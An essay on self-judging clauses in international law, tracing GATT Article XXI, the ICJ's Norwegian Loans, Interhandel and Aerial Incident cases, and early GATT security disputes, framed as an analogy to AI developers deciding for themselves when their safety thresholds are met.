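# Self-judging clauses in international law, and what they show about AI developers who judge their own safety thresholds

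## What a self-judging clause is

A self-judging clause is a treaty provision that gives the state relying on it some authority to decide whether the provision's conditions are met. Most such clauses are exceptions. A state promises, for example, to keep its market open or to give evidence to foreign prosecutors, but reserves the right to refuse where it considers that its security or another essential interest is in danger. Governments have written these clauses since 1890, and they still disagree with one another and with judges about how much a court can review after a state has decided. A similar question now arises for developers of advanced AI systems. Several of them publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to defined levels of dangerous capability. The developer alone decides whether its model has reached such a level, and therefore whether its promise to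 apply the safeguards takes effect.

### The parts of the clause

The best-known example is Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty whose text the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1994. Its drafters provided that nothing in the agreement should "prevent any contracting party from taking any action which it considers necessary" to protect "its essential security interests", so long as the action comes under one of three heads:

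- (i) it relates to fissionable materials or the materials from which they derive;
- (ii) it relates to the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war, or to other goods that go directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment;
- (iii) it is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A security exception has three parts. The trigger is the circumstance that must exist before a state may use the exception. The protected interest is what the state says it is defending, here its essential security. Necessity is the judgment that a particular measure, such as a ban on steel from a hostile neighbour, is needed to protect that interest. The words "which it considers" let the state that takes the measure judge some of these parts for itself.

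It is unclear how much of GATT Article XXI(b) the words "it considers" leave to the state's own judgment. They might apply only to "necessary", or also to "essential security interests", or to everything that follows, so that a government would decide for itself even whether there was a war. *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009) examines a near-identical exception in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and takes a middle position. It argues that the state certainly decides what is necessary, and possibly what its essential security interests are, but that a tribunal can establish objectively whether the goods are arms or whether an emergency in international relations exists. There is a good practical reason for this division, since a list of three circumstances would not restrain any state that could decide for itself whether its own circumstances were on the list.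 Russia nonetheless argued before a WTO panel that Article XXI(b) was "totally self-judging".

Drafters can put self-judging and objective conditions in the same article. In a 1986 convention on criminal matters, France and Djibouti agreed that either could refuse the other's request for assistance if it "considers" that compliance would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The same article allows refusal where the offence is not punishable in both countries, but that condition omits "considers", and anyone can check it against the two criminal codes.

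### Implicit, explicit and reinforced self-judgment

Three treaties that the United States signed within about a decade show the different degrees of self-judgment that states have claimed. Its 1995 investment treaty with Albania protects a party's right to apply "measures necessary for" the protection of its essential security interests. A government that called this clause self-judging would be claiming implicit self-judgment, because it would have to argue from the subject matter alone that judges should not rule on security. Argentina made that argument about very similar wording after its financial crisis of 2001–2002, and the arbitral tribunals rejected it.

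Schill's *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement* compares the Albanian treaty with the 1998 treaty with Mozambique, which covers "measures that it considers necessary". The words "it considers" make the self-judgment explicit. The 2006 trade agreement with Peru keeps this explicit wording and adds a footnote saying that if a party invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". This is reinforced self-judgment, in which the text also bars review.

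### Auto-interpretation

The commentary chapter *Article 31* begins from the point that nobody can apply a treaty without first forming a view of what it means. Courts settle conflicts between such views within a country, but Shaw's textbook *International Law* notes that there is no system of courts with "comprehensive and compulsory jurisdiction" over disputes between countries. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have consented.

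The international lawyer Leo Gross set out the theory of auto-interpretation in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation* (1953). Duncan Hollis summarises it in *Art and Auto-Interpretation of Treaties* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The parties to a treaty can always agree on one reading of it or authorise a tribunal to decide on one, but in most cases they have done neither. Each state then interprets its duties for itself, which is called auto-interpretation, and no state's reading binds the others. A reading on which the parties have agreed is called an authentic interpretation, and it has the same legal value as the provision itself, according to *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law* (2016).

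Gross (1965), in *Problems of International Adjudication and Compliance with International Law*, mocked colleagues who had read the United Nations Charter loosely to defend the American quarantine of Cuba. He proposed a satirical rule under which no law would limit the measures that a state judged best for its own survival. He added that "every state acts at its peril" under such a rule, and that small states should use it cautiously, since stronger ones might accuse them of flouting the law and punish them.

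For example, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States questioned whether its stated reasons amounted to such events, as Schill and Briese recount. Each government was entitled to its own reading, and no court had authority to choose between them.

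A self-judging clause does more than write auto-interpretation into a treaty. A state that misreads an ordinary duty has broken the treaty, however sincere it was, and the other parties may treat it as being in breach. But when an exception depends on what the state itself considers necessary, a state that is honestly mistaken about the need has still met the condition, and the other parties must accept the result. The clause matters most where the parties have given a court jurisdiction, because without a court each state would judge for itself anyway.

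Hollis doubts whether even a court brings the finality Gross hoped for. The ICJ and the United States Supreme Court disagreed about the remedy that the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires when police fail to tell a foreign detainee about the right to contact a consulate. The Supreme Court kept to its own reading in cases that did not involve the Mexican nationals whom the ICJ had named.

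### Jurisdiction, justiciability and the standard of review

When a government tells a court that a matter is self-judging, it may mean any of three things, and governments have not always said which.

A self-judging clause may mean that the court lacks jurisdiction, the power to hear the dispute, which in international law comes from the parties' consent. For example, in 1946 the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction except over domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". If an objection to jurisdiction succeeds, the court dismisses the case without considering anything else.

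It may instead mean that the question is non-justiciable, meaning that the court has jurisdiction over the dispute but cannot decide this question, either because the parties have said so or because there are no legal criteria for answering it. India and Singapore agreed on a clause of this kind, which bars arbitral tribunals from reviewing the merits of a decision taken on security grounds. The tribunal must accept that decision but can still rule on the rest of the case.

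Or the government may mean only that the court should apply a lighter standard of review. The court then examines the claim but asks a narrower question than it otherwise would, and it may still reject the claim. In the WTO case over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit, Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that the matter was non-justiciable. The panel rejected both arguments and reviewed the claim.

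Schill and Briese had concluded ten years earlier, from state practice and the case law at the time, that self-judging clauses do not generally remove jurisdiction but do lower the standard of review. This is now the usual view among international courts and tribunals, though the United States still contests it at the WTO.

The same paper distinguishes discretion from deference. Under a self-judging clause, a state has discretion, an entitlement granted by its treaty partners, and a tribunal that overrides a decision within the bounds of that discretion exceeds its own powers. Deference is restraint that a court chooses to exercise and can withdraw. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend certain rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Neither condition depends on what the state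 considers, but the European Court of Human Rights still leaves governments a wide margin. It reasoned in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978) that national authorities are closer to the emergency than an international judge. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), by contrast, the ICJ refused the United States any measure of discretion over whether its use of force had been necessary for self-defence. Courts therefore do not always defer to states on security, which is one reason why governments have wanted discretion written into their treaties.

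### Good faith

Courts have settled on a lighter standard, good-faith review. Its legal basis is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 26 requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 31 requires anyone interpreting it to do so in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in light of its object and purpose. Neither article exempts self-judging clauses. A state that invokes such a clause is performing the treaty, so it must invoke the clause in good faith.

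Lawyers also reach the same conclusion through administrative law. Most legal systems give officials discretion and have some doctrine against abusing it. French law, for example, prohibits *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a power for a purpose other than the one for which the legislature granted it. Schill and Briese propose borrowing from these doctrines to define what good-faith review involves, mostly through procedural limits, so that a court can catch an abuse without weighing the national interest itself.

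Suppose a government bans steel from a hostile neighbour and cites its security. A court reviewing the ban for correctness would ask whether it was needed and whether a quota would have worked as well. A court reviewing for good faith leaves those questions to the government and asks whether ministers were honestly acting for the interest they name, and whether a ban on steel has some sensible connection with it. Ministers who imposed the ban to please domestic steelmakers and thought of the security reason afterwards would fail this review. The 2019 WTO panel framed the review as a plausibility test, under which the measure must not be implausible as protection of the stated interest.

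One can accept the duty of good faith and still deny that a court may enforce it. The American government's 1993 statement to Congress on NAFTA, which Schill quotes, described the security exception as "self-judging in nature" and said that each government would expect the other to apply it in good faith. On that view, governments owe one another good faith and enforce the duty through diplomacy. The counterargument is that a court with jurisdiction over disputes about a treaty also has jurisdiction over all the duties that go with performing it, including good faith, unless the parties have excluded good faith from its jurisdiction. This argument is much weaker where they have done so expressly, as India and Singapore arguably did.

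### A safety valve, or a promise its maker can cancel

The case for self-judging clauses is that without them states would sign fewer and shallower treaties. Schill and Briese call them a safety valve, because a government can bind itself in ordinary times if it knows it can step out when something vital is at stake. Their encouraging example is the New York Convention of 1958, under which states enforce commercial arbitration awards made abroad, but the competent authority may refuse if it "finds" that enforcement would be contrary to public policy. Schill and Briese regard this clause as entirely self-judging, and one critic in the 1970s thought it the greatest single threat to international commercial arbitration. Yet refusals have been rare, and courts in most countries have read "public policy" narrowly. The example is somewhat favorable to self-judging clauses, because the judges are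 mostly national courts, usually with no stake in the award, whereas under a security exception the judge is the government that wants to be released.

It is hard to establish whether states would refuse to join treaties without self-judging clauses. In 1964 the law professor Roger Fisher suggested that the United States might accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction if it could veto judgments after the Court delivered them. Gross called this inducement "unverified" and added that no state would go to the expense of a case against the United States if the loser could cancel the result. Fisher's veto is cruder than a treaty exception, but part of Gross's objection applies to treaty exceptions too, because an escape right makes a treaty easier to sign and also makes the other side's signature worth less.

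Taken further, this becomes the case against self-judging clauses altogether. In the *Norwegian Loans* case of 1957, the ICJ judge Hersch Lauterpacht considered a French declaration that let France determine the extent of its own obligation to appear before the Court. He thought it was invalid, and "a declaration of a political principle and purpose" rather than a legal instrument. The principle behind his view is old. *Changing State Authority in Treaty Interpretation* quotes the English bishop Benjamin Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law "is truly the Law Giver". In 1925 the ICJ's predecessor relied on a related maxim, that nobody may be judge in their own case. The Council of the League of Nations had to award the region of Mosul to Turkey or Iraq, and the League's Covenant did not settle whether the disputing parties' votes should count. The court held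 that they should not. Guggenheim (1953), in *What Is Positive International Law?*, points out that counting them would have given each disputant a veto over the decision.

The court in that case was filling a gap, but parties who write "which it considers" into a treaty have left no gap to fill, so Schill sees no problem with the clause's validity if both sides agreed to it. This seems right, but two states can also validly agree to something that binds neither of them. The value of a self-judging promise therefore depends on what else constrains the state. Schill lists a narrow scope, a duty to give reasons, a procedural framework, political pressure, and supervision by courts. Few clauses have all of these. A state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events on which it relies, but the treaty gives no court the power to review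 them. Article XXI(b) of the GATT lists triggers but imposes no express duty to give reasons, and Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

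## States that reserved the right to decide a court's jurisdiction, 1890–1960

Governments first used self-judging clauses to keep disputes away from arbitrators. In 1890 Guatemala and El Salvador agreed to arbitrate their disputes, except any that either country believed threatened its autonomy and independence. They probably took the idea from the First Conference of American Republics, held in Washington in 1889 and 1890, where delegates drafted a general arbitration agreement with a similar exception. The draft never became a treaty.

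### Vital interests, honour and independence

After the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments concluded dozens of bilateral arbitration treaties within a few years. Many followed the Anglo-French treaty of 1903 and excluded disputes that touched a party's vital interests, independence or honour. Some treaties explicitly let each party judge this for itself, requiring only that it "consider" its vital interests to be involved. Many others did not specify who would decide, but lawyers of the time generally accepted that each party decided for itself, and the scholar Robert Wilson still presumed so in 1929.

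The jurists Heinrich Lammasch and Otfried Nippold objected that states must apply their treaties in good faith and so could not invoke such an exception arbitrarily. Their argument had little effect. Most writers on the arbitration treaties did not discuss good faith, and an aggrieved state had nowhere to raise the argument, because the only tribunal that could have heard it was the one the other party had refused to attend.

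Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, found that nobody had ever applied a treaty of this kind, in which a state decides the tribunal's jurisdiction for itself, against an unwilling defendant. The treaties let two governments arbitrate if both wished to, which they could have done anyway. After the First World War governments mostly stopped writing such treaties. The 1921 treaty between Germany and Switzerland and the Locarno arbitration treaties of 1925 let the tribunal decide any dispute about its own jurisdiction. In a United Nations survey of more than two hundred treaties from 1928 to 1948, Lauterpacht found perhaps six in which a state kept that decision for itself.

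The Pact of Bogotá, which the American states concluded in 1948, is an example of the newer design. It still excludes matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but if the parties disagree about whether a matter is domestic, either can ask the ICJ to decide. Governments therefore kept the exception but gave up the right to be its only judge. This is some evidence against the claim that states will not sign without a self-judging clause, but it is not strong, because Lauterpacht counted the treaties and did not report how often anyone used them.

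### The Optional Clause

The self-judging clause reappeared in 1946 in the declarations by which states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction. Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs how the Court works, is known as the Optional Clause. It allows a state to declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has accepted the same obligation. These disputes may concern the interpretation of a treaty, any question of international law, facts that would amount to a breach, or reparation. A state may attach reservations to its declaration.

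Each state writes its own declaration, so two states rarely accept exactly the same terms. Under the principle of reciprocity, a state that is sued may rely on the reservations of the state suing it. The International Court of Justice gave an example in its *Interhandel* judgment (1959). The United States had accepted jurisdiction only over disputes that arose after 26 August 1946, while Switzerland had set no such limit. If the United States had sued Switzerland over an older dispute, Switzerland could have relied on the American limit in its defence. A state cannot use reciprocity to rely on a restriction that the other side never made.

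The American declaration also excluded matters essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States "as determined by the United States of America". The Senate had added those eight words, often called the Connally reservation after the senator who proposed them. Other governments copied the formula, and in July 1957 Lauterpacht listed France, Mexico, Pakistan, India, South Africa and Liberia. India and South Africa had cancelled their earlier acceptances of the Court's jurisdiction to put the formula into new ones. In April 1957 the United Kingdom excluded questions that in its own opinion affected its national security.

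A state with such a reservation could wait until another state sued it and then determine that the dispute was domestic. Reciprocity gave the same power to every state it might want to sue.

### Norwegian Loans

France was the first to suffer from this. The International Court of Justice's *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957) arose from bonds that the Norwegian state and two state-backed banks had sold in France and elsewhere between 1885 and 1909. France said the bonds contained a gold clause, a promise to pay interest and principal at their value in gold, but Norway disputed this. The Bank of Norway stopped converting its notes into gold in 1914, resumed twice, and stopped again in 1931. A 1923 Norwegian law let debtors who owed gold postpone payment if the creditor refused banknotes at face value.

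France first complained in 1925, and the two governments corresponded about the bonds for thirty years. France proposed a commission of experts, arbitration and the ICJ. Norway declined each proposal and said the bondholders should sue in Norwegian courts, which they never did.

In July 1955 France brought the case to the ICJ under the Optional Clause. Norway had accepted the Court's jurisdiction subject only to reciprocity. France had excluded matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway argued mainly that the case concerned only Norwegian law, on which an international court could not rule. It added that if "there should still be some doubt", it would rely on the French reservation, and it declared itself convinced that the dispute was domestic.

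France replied that both countries had signed a 1907 Hague convention on the recovery of contract debts, so neither could call such debts a domestic matter. The Court answered that the convention only obliged a creditor state to try arbitration before using force. The Court then held, by twelve votes to three, that it had no jurisdiction. It reasoned that jurisdiction rests on the common will of the parties and extends only as far as their two declarations coincide. The French declaration was the narrower one, so Norway could exclude whatever it understood to be domestic. The majority did not ask whether Norway's understanding was correct or even reasonable.

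The Court also declined to consider whether the French reservation was valid. Neither party had questioned it, since France stood by its declaration and Norway was relying on it. The Court therefore treated the reservation as an expression of the parties' common will and gave effect to it "without prejudging the question". Vice-President Badawi considered the reservation conclusive when a defendant invokes it against the state that made it (*Separate Opinion of M. Badawi, Vice-President*, 1957). Judge Basdevant also saw no need to consider its validity, but he disagreed with the majority about how to interpret Norway's reliance on the reservation (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant*).

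### Lauterpacht's argument and the replies to it

Lauterpacht agreed that the Court had no jurisdiction, but he thought this was because France had never validly accepted it, so there was no valid French declaration for Norway to rely on. He called the French clause an "automatic reservation", because once a defendant invoked it the Court could only record the defendant's decision.

He argued that because France had bound itself only to the extent that it alone considered itself bound, it had not bound itself at all. He found the same rule in national contract law. The French Civil Code, for example, makes an obligation void if it depends on a condition wholly within the debtor's control. If a borrower promises to repay a loan whenever the borrower thinks it appropriate, the lender has nothing to enforce.

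Lauterpacht answered the objection that most treaties are binding even though each party interprets them for itself. He replied that such treaties fix the content of the duty and do not oblige either party to accept the other's reading. The French reservation, by contrast, obliged the other party to accept France's determination.

Lauterpacht thought that the reservation left almost no real obligation, even though it covered only domestic matters. Tariffs, immigration and the treatment of foreigners had all been treated as domestic matters at some time, and most disputes arise from what a government does on its own territory or under its own legislation. Even a territorial dispute might qualify. In 1955 Argentina refused to take its Antarctic dispute with the United Kingdom to the ICJ, partly on the ground that the British declaration excluded questions within exclusive British jurisdiction.

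This part of Lauterpacht's case depends on the breadth of the word "domestic", so it is weaker against a narrower clause. He added the British security reservation to his list only with a "perhaps" and "to some limited extent". The argument is also weaker against a clause that two states have negotiated. Schill and Briese defend negotiated clauses but concede that doubts about validity have some merit when a state writes the clause alone, as France did.

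The most important reply is that a government must interpret such a reservation in good faith. Norway conceded this in its written objections, even though it was the state invoking the clause and the concession limited its own freedom. It said that invoking the reservation in a case that was manifestly not domestic would be an abuse of rights and would not prevent the Court from acting. If Norway was right, a state with such a reservation is still bound, because it cannot escape the Court by a dishonest determination.

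Lauterpacht had taken a similar view in 1953, in a report to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. In 1957 he changed his mind. He accepted that a government must invoke the reservation in good faith, but argued that this duty has legal meaning only if somebody impartial can find that the government has broken it. The governments that wrote these reservations had denied the Court any power to do so, saying that their own sense of duty, public opinion and their reputation would restrain them.

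He also objected on practical grounds that the Court could not find a determination dishonest, and not just mistaken, without examining the merits of the dispute that the defendant said it could not hear. He thought bad faith would rarely be obvious, because a state could plausibly call so many matters domestic. This objection seems overstated. Two years later, the *Interhandel* case showed that judges can test whether a matter is domestic without deciding who is right. That test cannot prove bad faith, but it can identify claims of domestic jurisdiction that are hard to believe.

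In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the ICJ reviewed whether France had invoked a self-judging clause in good faith, but that clause was an exception to a duty to assist with criminal investigations, and the Court's jurisdiction did not depend on it. Lauterpacht addressed the harder case, in which the state's determination takes away the jurisdiction of the only body that could review it.

Lauterpacht also objected that the French reservation conflicted with the text of the Statute. Article 36(6) provides that the Court decides any dispute about its own jurisdiction, but under the reservation the French government would decide it. He compared this to a state accepting the Court's jurisdiction on condition that the judges vote unanimously, or that judges of certain nationalities stay out of the case. He wrote that a state may accept as little jurisdiction as it likes, but the Court must decide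 whether a given dispute falls within what the state has accepted.

Defenders of the reservation had tried to reconcile it with Article 36(6). Some said that when the Court declines a case because of the reservation, the Court is still the one deciding. Lauterpacht called this a verbal argument, since the Court would only be recording the defendant's decision. Others said that once a government has made its determination, there is no dispute left to settle, because nobody denies that it made one. Lauterpacht pointed out that the parties still disagreed about whether the Court could hear the case.

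Lauterpacht's argument from Article 36(6) is the most secure part of his opinion, because it does not depend on how broad the reservation is or how honest the government might be, but it also applies least widely. The pre-war arbitration treaties were not subject to Article 36(6), as he acknowledged, and neither is a treaty exception that does not affect the Court's jurisdiction. His argument about obligation would apply to such an exception, but only to the extent that the state's decision is final.

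The majority answered that both parties had accepted the clause. Lauterpacht replied that parties cannot make an invalid instrument valid by staying silent, and that the Court must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction even if nobody raises the question. He added that a state that wrote an automatic reservation will not attack it, and a defendant that can win by relying on the other state's reservation has no reason to do so. The Court had gone ahead with an earlier case between France and the United States, over the rights of Americans in Morocco, although both declarations contained the formula. Lauterpacht explained that the United States had agreed to appear, so nobody had needed to rely on either declaration.

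The remaining question was what to do with an invalid clause. Courts often strike an invalid term from a contract and enforce the rest. Here, that would have meant deleting "as understood by the Government of the French Republic" and leaving the Court to apply the exclusion of domestic matters. Lauterpacht noted that this result would have been startling, because France would have gained from the removal of its own words and Norway would have lost its defence, but he did not think this objection was decisive.

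Lauterpacht rejected severance for another reason. A court may strike out a term only if it is not essential to the bargain, and these governments had treated the right to decide as essential. India and South Africa had given up acceptances that lacked the clause. In France, the rapporteur of the foreign affairs committee had assured the Chamber that the reservation safeguarded French rights in all circumstances. Severance would have left France subject to a jurisdiction that it had expressly refused, and the ICJ requires clear proof of consent. So Lauterpacht concluded that the whole acceptance was void. This seems the better view on the evidence he had, but that evidence concerned what governments wanted when they wrote the clause, and nobody had asked France whether it would rather lose the clause or the whole acceptance.

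This conclusion would also have affected other states with such reservations, since a state without a valid acceptance can neither sue nor be sued under the Optional Clause. Lauterpacht regretted that their governments had not had the chance to intervene, and noted that the judgment would bind only France and Norway. But he thought the reservation was already damaging the system, because reciprocity allowed even a state like Norway, which had accepted the Court's jurisdiction almost without conditions, to avoid it. He also remarked that governments gained prestige from appearing to accept the Court while keeping their freedom of decision.

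### Interhandel

In October 1957, three months after the judgment, Switzerland sued the United States, which had written the original formula. The dispute was about Interhandel, a Swiss company with a large holding in the American company General Aniline and Film Corporation. The United States had seized about 90 per cent of Interhandel's shares as enemy property because it believed that the German company I.G. Farben controlled Interhandel. A Swiss review authority decided in January 1948 that Interhandel was not an enemy company. Switzerland then asked for the shares back, and the United States refused.

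The United States made an ordinary legal argument that the matter was domestic, on the ground that international law leaves the seizure and retention of enemy property in wartime to the state that seizes it. It also declared that it had itself determined the sale of the shares to be a domestic matter. *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad* (Klaestad, 1959) quotes this second objection, which extended to "the passing of good and clear title to any person or entity".

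The International Court of Justice reviewed the ordinary legal argument and rejected it by fourteen votes to one. It used a method that its predecessor had developed in an advisory opinion on nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco. Without deciding the merits, the Court asked only whether Switzerland's legal grounds might be relevant and whether they raised questions of international law. Switzerland relied on the Washington Accord of 1946, in which the United States had promised to unblock Swiss assets. The two governments disagreed about what "unblock" and "Swiss assets" meant, and interpreting a treaty is a question of international law. The Court also observed that the legal authorities cited by the United States all concerned enemy property, whereas the question here was whether the property was enemy or neutral.

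The American determination raised the problem that Lauterpacht had wanted the Court to settle in 1957. The Swiss agent argued that good faith limits the discretion to invoke such a reservation, and that an arbitrary determination would be void. Meanwhile, the United States Supreme Court had revived Interhandel's lawsuit in the American courts, and the American agent maintained the objection but called it "somewhat academic" and "somewhat moot". The ICJ again left the question open, finding by ten votes to five that it did not need to rule on the objection. By nine votes to six, it dismissed the Swiss case because Interhandel had not yet exhausted its remedies in the American courts.

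The two American arguments differed somewhat, since one concerned keeping the shares and the other selling them. Still, the vote on the argument open to judicial review suggests that the American claim would have been weak without the words "as determined by the United States of America".

Some of the judges wanted to address the question. Klaestad took up the American determination first in his dissent, and Carry, the judge ad hoc, also disagreed with the majority's decision on it. Spender (1959), in *Separate Opinion of Sir Percy Spender*, concluded that because of the reservation the Court had no valid American acceptance before it. Lauterpacht (1959), in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, took the same view and objected to the way the majority had avoided the question. He argued that by dismissing the case only because Interhandel had remedies left, the Court had assumed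 that it had jurisdiction, both then and in any later case brought after the company had used them up.

### The Aerial Incident case

By then the United States had also become a claimant. In July 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner over Bulgaria, killing everyone on board, including American citizens. When the United States sued, Bulgaria invoked the American reservation through reciprocity and determined that the incident fell within its domestic jurisdiction.

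American lawyers now had to make the argument that Norway and Switzerland had made. They accepted that Bulgaria could rely on the reservation, but argued that it did not allow any state "to make an arbitrary determination, in bad faith". They said that calling the destruction of a foreign airliner domestic "would fly in the face of actuality". Bulgaria's use of the reservation was a good candidate for an obvious abuse, which is hard to reconcile with Lauterpacht's doubt that such cases would arise.

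The Court never ruled on the argument. In 1960 the United States withdrew it and asked the judges to discontinue the case. The argument had assumed that the Court could at least decide whether a determination was arbitrary, and the United States explained that it no longer believed this after further study of the reservation's history. It now said that a determination was "an absolute bar to jurisdiction irrespective of the propriety or arbitrariness of the determination". The United States had drafted the formula, and it was now confirming Lauterpacht's reading of what the drafters had intended. It did not share his conclusion that this made the acceptance void.

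In 1960 the United States gave up a claim over the deaths of its own citizens to keep its determinations free from review. The American lawyer Louis Sohn warned that year that claims on behalf of American investors abroad would probably fail for the same reason, since a foreign government could easily call its treatment of an investment domestic. Reciprocity therefore put a state that used a self-judging clause at a disadvantage, even though no court would review its use of the clause. But the disadvantage arose only when the state wanted to sue, and in 1960 it was not enough to make the United States change its policy.

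Ten other states have made reservations similar to the American one, and five of these reservations, including Mexico's and Liberia's, are still in force. The American reservation lapsed in 1986, when the United States ended its acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court has not decided whether reservations of this kind are valid.

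## The trade security exception and the habit of not using it, 1947–2016

While governments were attaching self-judging reservations to their acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, American officials were drafting a security exception for trade. This exception, Article XXI of the GATT, began as part of the charter of a planned International Trade Organization (ITO), which the United States had proposed in 1945. Governments negotiated the charter between October 1946 and March 1948. They took the GATT's text from the charter drafts and meant the GATT to apply provisionally until the charter came into force. The charter never came into force, and the GATT applied without it until 1995.

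### How "it considers" entered the text

The early drafts had no self-judging words. A draft from the beginning of 1947 exempted measures taken in time of war or other emergency and "relating to the protection of the essential security interests of a Member". It listed these measures alongside those protecting public morals and health, and it did not exempt any measure that was a disguised restriction on trade. Governments could refer questions about the security paragraphs to the ICJ.

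In May 1947 the United States proposed moving the security exceptions to the end of the charter, where they would apply to all of it. The ban on disguised restrictions stayed with the exceptions for morals and health, in what became Article XX. The American delegation then debated how much each member should judge for itself. The legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde studied the minutes of that debate in the American national archives, and the WTO panel in Ukraine's case against Russia summarised his findings in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019).

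The War Department's representative wanted each member to interpret the exception for itself, outside the charter's procedure for disputes. The U.S. delegation rejected this and then chose between two wordings. The first protected any action that a member "may consider to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, such as arms or an international emergency, so the member would judge both points. The second let the member judge only whether the action was necessary. Delegates who preferred the second feared that other countries would abuse the first. One of them said "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let any country escape it by pleading national security. They won the vote, and some of their colleagues reasoned that in practice the United States would not need an unlimited right to act alone.

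Mona Pinchis-Paulsen, a historian of trade law, studied the same deliberations in *Trade Multilateralism and National Security* (2019). She found that the American delegation vigorously opposed wording that would entrench unilateral interpretation, because the delegates thought it would destroy the ITO. A later version of the study, *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* (Pinchis-Paulsen, 2020), explains the text as a set of compromises between American agencies competing to define foreign and economic policy. These debates were internal, so they are better evidence of what American officials wanted than of what other governments agreed to.

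The other governments discussed the American proposal in Geneva on 24 July 1947. The Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency in international relations" was and what a member's "essential security interests" were. He thought the exception might be "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". Several peace treaties were still unsigned, he said, so his own government might claim an emergency, decide it needed as much home-grown food as possible, and protect its farmers whatever the charter required.

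The American delegate agreed that a loose exception would permit "anything under the sun". He said that the limit was mainly one of time, and that a member at war could determine its own security interests. By "other emergency" the drafters meant a period like the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it had put its imports and exports under rigid control. His answer explained what an emergency was, but not who would decide whether a few unsigned treaties amounted to one. The chairman of the meeting defended the text by saying that once the ITO was operating, the "atmosphere" inside it would be the only efficient guarantee against the kind of abuse the Dutch delegate had described.

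The Australian delegate then asked whether the charter's dispute procedure would still apply to the security article after the article moved to the end. The American delegate said it would. He added that nobody could claim that an action under the article violated the charter, but that a member harmed by the action could still seek redress. Australia accepted this and made no reservation.

His answer can support either side of the later dispute. A government that opposes review can read it to mean that a complaint may lead to compensation but never to a finding of breach. But the answer assumes the action falls under the security article, and the delegate did not say who would decide whether it did. Later that month a sub-committee deleted the clause on referring security questions to the ICJ, and by August the article had almost its present wording.

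### Czechoslovakia, cheese and shoes

The GATT's members first argued about Article XXI, the security exception, in 1949. The United States was restricting exports of scarce or militarily significant goods to Eastern Europe while licensing them to the Western European countries that received Marshall Plan aid. Czechoslovakia complained of discrimination and asked for details of the licences. The United States cited the exception and refused to name the goods it considered most strategic. Czechoslovakia replied that Article XXI covered supplies for a "military establishment", whereas the United States was controlling anything that might add to a country's "military potential", which could mean almost any product.

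Czechoslovakia asked the contracting parties to decide whether the United States had broken its obligations, and lost by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions. The delegates gave different reasons, so the vote does not establish that they thought the exception self-judging. The British delegate said that "every country must be the judge in the last resort" of its own security, while Cuba's delegate thought that the complaint had no factual basis and that the United States had justified its case. In 1951 the United States made a broader request, which did not formally mention Article XXI, and the contracting parties declared that the two countries were free to suspend all their GATT obligations towards each other.

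The same year, Denmark and the Netherlands complained about American limits on dairy imports. Congress had passed a law describing these limits as necessary for the country's essential security interests "in the existing emergency in international relations". The Danish delegate agreed with a Canadian colleague that national security seemed to have little connection with cheese. The State Department told a Senate committee that the law clearly violated the GATT, and the Under Secretary of Agriculture warned that protecting a few products in this way would give other countries "a good excuse for using the same exception" against American farm goods. Congress revised the law but did not repeal it. In November 1952 the contracting parties authorised the Netherlands to retaliate by limiting its imports of American wheat flour to 60,000 tonnes a year, and renewed the authorisation annually until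 1959.

Sweden made the most ambitious economic claim under the exception in 1975, when it announced import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. Its shoe industry had been shrinking since the 1960s. The government acknowledged that high production costs and a liberal import policy had caused the decline, but argued that the country needed a minimum capacity to make shoes in case of war. Other governments doubted that the GATT permitted this and complained that Sweden had given no detailed economic justification. Sweden said the quotas conformed to "the spirit of Article XXI" and offered to consult anyone affected. It ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in 1977, and the contracting parties never ruled on its claim.

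### The Falklands and Nicaragua

When Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, suspended imports from Argentina, as did Canada and Australia. Argentina called this "economic aggression" and pointed out that the UN Security Council had not authorised trade sanctions. The EC answered that it was exercising inherent rights, which Article XXI only reflected, and that it did not have to notify, justify or seek approval for the measures. It said that 35 years of GATT practice confirmed this. Spain's delegate thought that Britain could rely on the exception but doubted that countries outside the war could.

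Argentina asked the contracting parties for a formal interpretation of Article XXI, including an answer to Spain's doubt. The United States and several others saw no use in an interpretation, and informal consultations failed. In November 1982 governments adopted only a decision on keeping one another informed of security measures. No panel ever reviewed the embargo.

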